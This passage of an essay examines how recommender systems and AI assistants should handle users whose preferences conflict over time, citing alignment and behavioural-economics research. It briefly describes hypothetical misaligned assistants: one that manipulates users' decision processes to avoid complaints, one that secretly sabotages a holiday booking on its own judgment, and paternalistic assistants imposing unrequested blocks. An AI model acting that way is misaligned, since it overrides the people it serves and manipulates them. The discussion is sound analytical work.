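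| More moreish | 0.75 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 |
| As moreish as she will tolerate | 0.75 | 0.67 | 6 | 0 |

The platform observes the number of items but not her welfare. In both the second and third rows, its users go from four items to five, but in one case they are better off than before and in the other they lose half of what they were getting from the service. If the platform keeps raising p because sessions keep getting longer, it will reach the last row, where using the service is worth nothing to her. With any further increase she stops coming, because system 2 foresees what will happen and controls the decision to start. Kleinberg and colleagues think this explains why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

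Moreishness isn't always harmful, since an item that makes system 1 want more may also be more enjoyable for system 2. Suppose v = 1.5 + p, while q stays at 0.75. Welfare is then highest at p = 0.5, where she consumes five items and her welfare is 3. As p rises further, sessions keep getting longer until she consumes about 9.4 items and her welfare is zero. A platform guided only by session length would therefore raise p beyond 0.5.

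Engagement can also mislead when there is no inner conflict. Someone may spend an hour watching a series of instructional videos when one short video would have answered her question. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that engagement is a reasonable guide to welfare if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. Whether a given service meets those conditions is an empirical question.

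They openly side with system 2, treating its preferences as the person's "actual" preferences and system 1 as an obstacle to them. The guest's enjoyment of eating more crisps therefore counts for nothing once system 2 has had enough. This is easy to accept when someone is scrolling in a daze, but harder when they are laughing at every clip. They assume system 2's authority, as Shefrin and Thaler do with the planner's.

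### Steering an algorithm despite oneself

In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) asks when a user can train an algorithm to recommend what she wants, even though it is designed only to maximise engagement. In his model, the algorithm recommends an item, system 2 decides whether to open it, and system 1 then determines how long she stays. The algorithm updates its estimate of what kind of user she is based on whether she opened the item, then recommends another.

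Shirali treats this as a Stackelberg game, in which leaders commit to strategies and a follower then makes its best response. The users are the leaders, and each kind of user decides how often to open each kind of item. The algorithm is the follower and responds with full information about those strategies.

One of his examples is a woman who opens a music service at work because she wants calm music. She is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. Suppose calm music is worth 100 to her on each turn and the singer 60, and she listens for 10 minutes when she opens calm music and 20 when she opens the singer. If she opens everything, the algorithm gets the most listening time by recommending the singer. If she opens the singer less than half the time, recommending the singer yields less than 10 minutes on average, and calm music becomes the better recommendation.

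But at first the algorithm can't distinguish her from listeners who really do want the singer. If users like her are common enough, it starts with calm music, because they would often refuse anything else. If they are rare, it starts with the singer, and she can show that she is different only by refusing. Refusing gives her nothing on that turn and then calm music, worth 100 to her, on every later turn, whereas accepting gives her 60 on every turn. If she discounts by a factor γ (gamma) per turn, refusing is better when γ is above 60/100.

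Shirali expresses this as the number of turns she has to look ahead. If r_b is her reward from the item she wants and r_a her reward from the tempting one, she succeeds when

1/(1 − γ) > r_b/(r_b − r_a)

Here the right side is 100/40, or 2.5 turns. If the singer were worth 90 to her, it would be 10 turns, because she would gain only 10 per turn by refusing and would take longer to make up the loss. A user who looks far enough ahead accepts a fixed loss to correct the algorithm. Otherwise, she lets the algorithm shape her behavior, opening the singer every time and losing 40 per turn.

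Steering is easier if she can send a signal that takes a little effort. Suppose the service adds a button that only registers that she isn't interested, and pressing it takes 5 units of effort. She can open the singer just under half the time and press the button every time it appears. On the first turn she gets about 30 − 5 = 25 on average instead of nothing, and the algorithm still learns what kind of user she is. The number of turns she has to look ahead falls from 2.5 to (100 − 30 + 5)/40, or about 1.9. When the singer is worth 90, it falls from 10 to 6.

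The button works because it lets her identify herself without giving up every song. The algorithm changes its recommendation only because she listens to the singer too rarely for the singer to be worth recommending, not because she wants the change. If a user pressed the button and then listened every time, the recommendations would stay the same.

In this model, system 2's preferences when the session begins are the ones that count. Shirali allows the same woman to want the singer's songs that evening, when she is relaxing, so he does not assume that work is more important than pleasure. He does assume that system 2 knows what each kind of music is worth to it and discounts exponentially. Its preferences therefore never reverse, and the only inconsistency is in how long she listens.

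That assumption matters a lot because refusing is the kind of task people put off. Suppose her γ is 0.9, so that she looks 10 turns ahead, but she has a β of 0.5 and is naive about it. She values refusing now at 450 and opening the singer once more before refusing next time at 465, so she puts off refusing. She makes the same comparison every turn and never corrects the algorithm, even though she looks four times as far ahead as the formula requires.

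### What else a system could ask or observe

The system could tell the three viewers apart by asking each of them in the afternoon what she wants to do at eleven o'clock the next night and what she expects to do. It could also offer to lock the app in advance.

| Viewer | Wants to | Expects to | Would give something up for a lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiast | Watch | Watch | No |
| Naive | Stop | Stop | No |
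| Sophisticated | Stop | Watch | Yes, up to 2 units |

The lock alone would identify only the sophisticated viewer. A company would be wrong to take a naive viewer's refusal of the lock as approval of its service. Demand for a lock is also a noisy signal, since many gym members accepted both contracts to exercise more and contracts to exercise less.

A viewer's stated goals identify her as naive if she means what she says. But people may state the goals they think they ought to have, and Armstrong and Mindermann point to evidence that changing the order of questions can change how people judge their own values. Speech is also behaviour, so their theorem still applies when a system includes her answers in its data. The system has to assume that her answers are sincere and that a preference she reports in the afternoon should count at eleven.

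Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms use small amounts of such evidence to interpret the much larger record of behaviour. If satisfaction in surveys rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but moreish. If more users choose to add breaks to their feeds as engagement grows, the growth is probably harming them. If automatic play increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. They acknowledge that such readings depend on a designer's assumptions about how breaks or automatic play affect people, and "cannot be inferred from data alone".

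Regret is hard to use as a measure of welfare. In the example where value rises with moreishness, the user is best off when she consumes, on average, one item per session that she would rather have skipped. Removing everything she regrets would lower her welfare from 3 to 2. A platform could also eliminate regret by driving her away. The regret she reports also depends on when the system asks. At seven in the morning, even the enthusiast may wish she had gone to bed, because the pleasure is over and a tired day is ahead, although she would make the same choice again.

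All of this evidence may agree. If the viewer says in the afternoon that she wants to stop, pays for a lock, is glad of it the next day and buys it again, a system has good reason to infer that she prefers an early night at almost every hour except eleven o'clock. It could even infer that her β is 0.5, her pleasure 6 and her tiredness 10. By those figures, another hour is worth +1 to her while she is watching and −4 by the standard she applies at other times, but no further measurement would determine which of the two values the system should act on.

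## Whose instructions an AI assistant should follow

Unlike a video service, which has to guess what a viewer wants, an AI assistant takes instructions, and a person in conflict can give it contradictory ones. Suppose a woman tells her assistant at noon to block all purchases from 10 p.m. until the next morning. At 11 p.m. she finds a coat she likes and tells the assistant to lift the block.

Suppose the coat gives her 60 units of pleasure tonight, but she loses 100 units later, when she would rather have the money. Her β is 0.5 and her δ is 1. At noon, the pleasure and the loss are both in the future, so the purchase is worth 0.5 × (60 − 100) = −20 to her. At 11 p.m., it is worth 60 − 0.5 × 100 = +10. If she weighed the pleasure and the loss equally, it would be worth −40.

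The assistant is in much the same position as the friend who held the two rewards, but the friend dealt with only one woman. A company that decides how its assistant should answer her is deciding for all its users, and it may also earn money from the coat.

### The latest order or the earlier one

Assistants normally obey the latest instruction. If she moves a meeting from three o'clock to four, the first time no longer matters. This rule is useful because it keeps her in control and doesn't require the assistant to have a theory of her mind. However, she gave the noon instruction to limit what she could do at 11 p.m. At noon she would give up as much as 20 units for a block that held, but a block that ends whenever she asks is worth nothing to her if she knows she will ask.

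*The self-unalignment problem* (Kulveit and rosehadshar, 2023) discusses conflicts of this kind. One reader suggested that an AI should simply do what people say and avoid doing damage. Kulveit replied that following most instructions already takes a fairly complex model of what the words mean, and that an AI strictly forbidden to do damage might have to do nothing. Doing what people say is also a problem in the case of the woman with the coat, because she has said both things.

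Enforcing the earlier instruction gives her the block she asked for. But suppose the railway has cancelled her last train, and at 11 p.m. she wants a hotel room worth 300 units more to her than it costs. The assistant should book the room, because she almost certainly didn't mean the block to leave her in a railway station. This is a sensible interpretation of the noon instruction, so the assistant doesn't have to side with anyone against it.

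That reasoning doesn't help with the coat, which is the kind of purchase she had in mind at noon. But the noon instruction doesn't take priority just because it came first, as the example of the man who planned on fish shows.

### What she wants in the long run

The assistant might instead serve her long-run self. With equal weights the coat is worth −40, so it would keep the block. But this verdict depends on what the conflict consists of. Armstrong (2017), in *Resolving human inconsistency in a simple model*, describes a person who receives two kinds of reward, one short-term (R_s) and one long-term (R_l). At each turn t she wants to maximise the sum, over all future turns, of

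γ_l^τ × R_l + γ_s^τ × R_s

where τ (tau) is the number of turns until the rewards arrive. The discount factor γ_s is smaller than γ_l, so short-term rewards lose value faster with distance. She makes plans around her long-term rewards and then abandons them when a short-term one comes near.

Let one turn last half a day, with γ_s = 0.5 and γ_l = 1. Suppose the coat increases short-term reward by 60 units and reduces long-term reward by 40 units on the same night.

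| Source of the conflict | Pleasure | Cost | Value at noon | Value at 11 p.m. | Value with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present bias, β = 0.5 | 60 | 100 | −20 | +10 | −40 |
| Two kinds of reward | 60 | 40 | −10 | +20 | +20 |

Both women ask for the block at noon and want it lifted at 11 p.m. Weighing everything equally favours the block for the first woman and the coat for the second. By that standard, the first overrates the coat at night and the second underrates it at noon. An assistant can't tell from the instructions alone which woman it is serving.

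Armstrong considers three ways to make his person consistent and finds none of them ideal. One is to freeze her weights at a particular moment. If the assistant freezes them at noon, a pleasure of 60 tonight counts as 30, so the block stays. A pleasure of 60 tomorrow night counts as 7.5, and one a week from tonight counts as about 0.002. The assistant would deny her that last pleasure to preserve a hundredth of a unit of long-term reward. Freezing the weights at 11 p.m. would let her have the coat, but within days her short-term pleasures would still count for almost nothing.

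Vanessa Kosoy replied to Armstrong that freezing is correct by definition, because an agent designing a new agent would rationally give it the designer's current aims. But this reasoning applies equally to the woman at noon and at 11 p.m., so it doesn't settle which of those two selves should be the designer.

Another option is to give both rewards the same discount factor. She would then want the coat at noon as well, and the assistant would start planning for pleasures she had never included in her long-term plans.

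Armstrong's remaining option starts from how the shopper sees her own life. If she regards late shopping as a sin, the assistant can remove it. If she regards it as a quirk, the assistant should leave about as much of it as there is now, or slightly less if she considers it an indulgence. Someone who shops late on six nights a month might keep the six purchases she enjoys most. This option is the most attractive of the three, but it takes her present habits as the standard, and she may shop on six nights only because nothing has ever stopped her. Her view of the habit may also change during the day, from a sin at noon to a quirk at eleven at night.

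A more ambitious proposal is to work out what she would want if she knew more and had thought for longer. Eliezer Yudkowsky called this coherent extrapolated volition. Kulveit and rosehadshar think it addresses the right problem but is far from anything engineers could write as a training objective. They also doubt that consulting people's preferences about their own preferences helps much, since these can conflict too, and a person could settle into many different stable combinations. Charlie Steiner, commenting on their post, accepts this and thinks many of these combinations are good. He may be right, but if careful reflection could lead her to either the block or the coat, the assistant would still be choosing for her.

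### A bargain between the parts

The assistant could also try to satisfy several selves instead of serving just one. Kulveit and rosehadshar picture a person as a set of parts with different goals, a shared model of the world, and a process that turns those goals into action. They treat alignment as a relation between two systems and ask whether a person is aligned with herself. They think that under most definitions she clearly isn't or the answer is unclear, and they call this self-unalignment. An AI that aims to be "aligned with her" must therefore handle her internal conflicts somehow, even if its designers never decided how.

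An AI assistant can respond to a user's internal conflict by following the output of the user's decision process, such as instructions, but this has risks. Suppose a user asks for help to be more productive at work, and the assistant works out that he would do more if he stopped caring about his friends, family, sports and art. A capable system may also learn how a person reaches decisions and then win approval by changing that process. For example, an assistant trained to avoid complaints might discourage users from setting blocks for themselves at noon, since those blocks lead to complaints at night.

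An assistant that aligns with the parts of a person uses the instructions to infer what each part wants, then works out a better bargain between the parts than the person could. It might allow the woman one late purchase a week, or put the coat on a list until payday. The approach is appealing because each side gets something.

Kulveit and rosehadshar object that the result can override a person's own way of settling internal conflicts. They imagine someone asking for help choosing a holiday with a partner. The assistant simulates years of the user's inner dialogue and concludes that the user secretly wants to break up, so it books somewhere horrible to provoke a quarrel. It may have considered every part of the user more fully than the user ever did, but nobody asked it to reconsider the relationship. The woman's noon instruction also settled a conflict, and if the assistant starts negotiating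 at 11 p.m., it has already undone part of what she arranged.

Any bargain also depends on what happens if the two sides don't agree. Her thrifty side can get what it wants by refusing every offer if the block stays in place, and her other side can do the same if the block comes off. The assistant therefore has to choose between the two instructions before the negotiation can begin.

Bargaining can favour a part for reasons that have little to do with how much its wishes matter. Kulveit and rosehadshar discuss a theorem by Andrew Critch, which shows that an AI acting for several parties with different beliefs must, if its policy is Pareto-optimal, over time give priority to the party whose beliefs best predict what the AI observes. Suppose her thrifty part thinks there is an 80% chance that she will regret a late purchase, and her other part thinks the chance is 40%. If the two parts start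 with equal weight, the thrifty part has eight times as much weight after three regretted purchases (0.8³ against 0.4³). Kulveit and rosehadshar find this "somewhat cruel". A part whose wishes are easy to work out would also have more capacity left for prediction, so parts with simple wishes could gain influence at the expense of parts with complicated ones.

### The standards of the job

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) think it is a mistake to align AI with anyone's preferences. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, some of which they can't measure on a single scale. Preferences also change with time and context, so it is unclear what matching them would mean for someone who wants different things at noon and at night. They want an AI to meet standards that suit its role and that everyone with a stake in them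 has negotiated. A narrow tool would have standards specific to its task, while a general assistant would try to live up to the ideal of a good assistant.

At 11 p.m., a good assistant would clearly book the hotel room, and it wouldn't pretend to be unable to lift the block. Before lifting the block for the coat, it would remind her what she said at noon and ask whether anything had changed. If she says that nothing has changed and she simply wants the coat, it is less clear what the assistant's role requires. People have not agreed whether an AI assistant should resemble a bartender, who may refuse to serve a customer, or a bank clerk, who has to hand over a customer's money.

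An agreed standard would still have an advantage, because she could know the rule before she gave either instruction. If the rule were that assistants hold a block for one night at most, its authority would come from public agreement rather than from one of her selves. But the shops would presumably be among the stakeholders and would have their own view of the rule.

AI developers have started to write down standards for their own systems, such as the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026. Kelley and Riedl (2026) cite it in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* when they argue that a truly helpful AI must balance people's long-term goals against their immediate preferences. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Google researchers Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) think that training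 on explicit principles makes a system depend less on users' ratings, but that such methods generally still judge outputs in isolation. That is a serious limitation here because setting the block is a reasonable response to the noon instruction and lifting it is a reasonable response to the later one, so a principle has to cover both responses together.

### Letting her choose how to handle a reversal

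The assistant could avoid much of this trouble by also asking her at noon what it should do if she later wants the block removed. She might tell it to refuse, to obey after a delay, or to obey once she has completed a tedious chore. The table shows the value of each result, with pleasure and cost weighted equally.

| Response to the 11 p.m. order | Coat | Hotel room |
|---|---|---|
| Obey at once | −40 | +300 |
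| Refuse until morning | 0 | 0 |
| Obey after a chore that costs her 15 units | 0 | +285 |
| Obey after one hour | 0 | +250 |

The chore stops her from getting the coat because she gains only 10 from the coat at 11 p.m., which is less than the chore's burden of 15. She will gladly do the same chore to get the hotel room, so the assistant doesn't have to judge whether her emergency is real.

With the one-hour delay, a request at 11 p.m. would allow a purchase only at midnight. If an hour is long enough for the extra weight on the present to wear off, she values that purchase at −20 and has no reason to make the request. Laibson's illiquid asset protects savings in the same way. The weakness is that making a request takes no effort, so she might make one at 10 p.m. "just in case" and find the block gone at 11. Adding a small chore to the delay would make that less tempting.

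She can also choose a chore too small to stop her, just as many savers in John's experiment seem to have chosen penalties that were too small. Some users will never answer the question, so the company's default will apply to them.

The settings don't bind her if she can change them at 11 p.m., but if she can never change them, one afternoon's decision governs the rest of her life. A reasonable compromise is that any change takes effect the next day and every setting expires after a month unless she renews it. A mistake about the coat would then last only one evening, and her choice to renew or not would show whether she still wants the arrangement after living with it.

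This arrangement favors her noon self, which writes the rules. Each time the rules stop a purchase, the 11 p.m. self loses something it values at 10. But the later self has a way out, and the arrangement relies on her own choices more than any of the other proposals do.

### How current systems behave

Evidence about how AI systems handle such conflicts is limited. Kelley and Riedl built GoalPref-Bench, a benchmark of 250 scenarios in which a person's long-term goal conflicts with an immediate preference. They had the language model GPT-4o write out each scenario in detail, including a goal that the person "genuinely" wants to achieve. In one, a person's taste for extreme workouts conflicts with the goal of avoiding injury.

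One model, Qwen3 235B, then played both the assistant and the user for ten rounds. The user kept pushing back, playing down the difficulties and asking for shortcuts. After each round, another model judged whether the assistant had moved from supporting the goal to accommodating the preference. In one condition the assistant had no information about the user, and in another it had a short profile. In a third, the user also argued from personal experience.

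The assistant became more likely to accommodate the preference as the conversation went on, with each round multiplying the odds by about 1.4 (a regression coefficient of 0.35). At that rate, an assistant with a 5% chance of accommodating it at the start would have about a 55% chance nine rounds later. Personal arguments multiplied the odds by about another 4.6 (a coefficient of 1.53), while the profile alone made no significant difference.

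These results suggest that a user who argues long enough at 11 p.m. could talk such an assistant out of a block, especially with a good story about her week. But the same model generated both sides of the conversation, and the researchers had instructed the simulated user to keep resisting. The benchmark also counts going along with the immediate preference as a failure, so it can't distinguish an assistant that gives in to pressure from one that respects a change of mind.

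Kelley and Riedl also tested nine models on single replies and found that the effect of knowing the user depended on the setting. When people asked for personal advice, the reply written with a profile was more accepting of their framing in only 27% of comparisons. In debates, it was more open to the user's view in 70%. Kelley and Riedl think the models behave like advisers when giving personal advice and like peers in debates. If so, the role that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want people to agree on already affects how a model uses personal information, even when nobody has specified that role.

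An assistant that weighs a user's interests tonight against their interests next month also needs to decide how much weight to give each. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether instructions could change this weighting in 12 models. They told each model to be future-oriented or present-oriented, then gave it a list of choices such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks. The discount factor they inferred from the answers could range from 0.62 to 0.95, so a fully responsive model would shift by 0.33 between the two instructions. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3 Mini came close. Some models, including GPT-4o, became less patient when told to think of the future.

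All 12 models are now old, and a few cents is a weak test. The more recent *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) found that language models were patient but unreliable. It reports hyperbolic discount rates below 0.005 for the models, compared with about 0.013 for people. If those rates are per day, $100 in a month is worth about $72 today to a typical person and at least $87 to the models. An assistant that applied this patience to the coat would usually side with the noon instruction, though a model's choices about hypothetical money may not predict how it treats a user's instructions.

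Rios-Sialer and colleagues also asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years, for someone who needed the money by a stated deadline. When the deadline was one to five years away, only the smaller sum could arrive in time. The small model they studied most closely, Qwen3-4B, chose the larger sum about half the time, mostly because of the order of the options. Only leading commercial models, such as o3, GPT-5.4 and the Claude models, chose correctly in 95% to 100% of cases. Altering Qwen3-4B's internal activity raised the relative odds of a long-term answer about 3.4 times. A developer may therefore be able to set how patient an assistant is, and would then have to decide whose patience it should match.

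The training method may already determine which of a user's changing preferences an AI assistant follows. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) summarise work by Micah Carroll and colleagues on people whose preferences change as they use a system. Imitating people's behaviour favours their early preferences, training on ratings favours their preferences after the interaction, and recommender systems favour whatever engages them at the time.

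### Paternalism and the exploitation of impulse

Critics of paternalism would say that the woman is an adult spending her own money and knows what the coat costs, so a machine should not refuse her. If it refuses because buying the coat is bad for her, it replaces her judgement with its designers'. Denton and colleagues, who want AI to serve people's long-term well-being, acknowledge this danger. They note that standards of well-being vary between people and cultures, and they don't want a single fixed idea of long-term welfare to replace immediate preferences.

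An assistant that mistakes a considered change of mind for weakness does more harm than a friend who makes the same mistake, because it wrongs every user who changes their mind at a late stage. GoalPref-Bench labels one of each person's wishes as the genuine one, but nobody provides that label in a real conversation. A system trained to score well on the benchmark might treat a miser's first enjoyable purchase in years as a relapse.

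The opposite objection is that obeying impulses isn't neutral either. Denton and colleagues use "alignment myopia" for training that relies on what pleases people in the moment and neglects what happens to them afterwards. Ratings of single replies reward comfort and convenience but don't record a loss of skill or a growing dependence on the system. If a shop runs the assistant, the 11 p.m. order is also a sale, and a system trained to increase sales could learn at what hour she gives in and show her the coat then.

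Recommender systems show how hard this problem is to escape. Platforms that once optimised for clicks moved to measures of long-term value. Denton and colleagues point out that these measures mostly track whether people keep coming back, which people also do with things they are addicted to. Kanwal and Tran cite a randomised study from before the 2018 American election in which people who lost access to Facebook reported greater well-being, though many had presumably been choosing to log in every day.

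Both objections are strongest when the assistant acts unasked. The charge of paternalism is hard to answer if the assistant blocks purchases on its own initiative, but much easier if she requested the block. Exploitation is likewise a harder charge to answer if the assistant chose when to show her the coat than if she found it herself. So an assistant shouldn't impose a block that nobody asked for or tempt someone who has asked for one. The 11 p.m. order remains difficult because she asked for both the block and the purchase.

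A cautious designer might want the assistant to act only when doing so would leave every version of the user at least as well off as doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues proposed a criterion of this kind, and Kanwal and Tran observe that it would probably often lead the assistant to do nothing. In this case, the effect of doing nothing depends on when the assistant applies the criterion, because inaction at 11 p.m. keeps the block in place, while inaction at noon would have meant there was no block.

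### When help weakens her own rules

What the assistant does tonight may also change how she handles the next temptation. If it lifts the block and agrees that a hard week justifies the coat, it gives her the kind of excuse that lets a person break a personal rule without seeing the breach as a precedent. A fluent assistant could come up with a new excuse each time she is tempted.

A less obvious drawback of keeping the block is that she doesn't learn whether she would have held out. The friend faced the same problem when he withheld the 60. Suppose she puts her chance of holding out unaided at 60%, like the woman in the simplified version of Bénabou and Tirole's model. Two successes on her own would raise that estimate to 84%, but if the assistant stops her every night, it stays at 60%. When she later finds herself in a shop without the assistant, she has no record of restraint to protect.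 Denton and colleagues cite a year-long study of cancer specialists whose expertise gradually eroded as they used AI. Self-control may not weaken the way professional skill does, but the study makes the worry reasonable.

Kanwal and Tran's theory tries to take effects like these into account. They treat a person's preferences as part of the system the AI is changing, and they would let the AI pursue her well-being only within certain constraints. The AI should avoid setting her immediate wants against her deeper commitments, and she should be able to endorse the outcome later. It should also limit how far and how fast it changes her, avoid making her factual beliefs less accurate, and keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants.

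The test of later endorsement, like a report of regret, depends on when the person is asked. After a year of blocks, the assistant has partly shaped the views of the person judging them.

The limit on influence has a different weakness. Kanwal and Tran measure influence by comparing her expected preferences under the assistant's policy with those under a baseline, such as minimal intervention. Suppose the comparison also includes her confidence in her own restraint. Without the block, she has a 60% chance of holding out, which would raise that confidence to 75%, and a 40% chance of giving in, which would lower it to 37.5%. The average is 60%, the same as with the block. The measured influence would therefore be zero, even though the block has prevented her from learning anything about herself. Kanwal and Tran say that their constraints are not uniquely correct and leave the exact measures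 open, so a better measure could compare the whole range of outcomes instead of the average.

The assistant could leave her some unblocked nights on which it only reminds her of what she said at noon. If she has a 40% chance of making a purchase that leaves her 40 worse off by the equal-weights standard, the expected loss on each of those nights is 16. That loss may be worth accepting if she hopes to manage without the block one day, but not if she is happy to rely on it permanently. Only she can say which she wants, and the assistant would do better to ask her in the afternoon.
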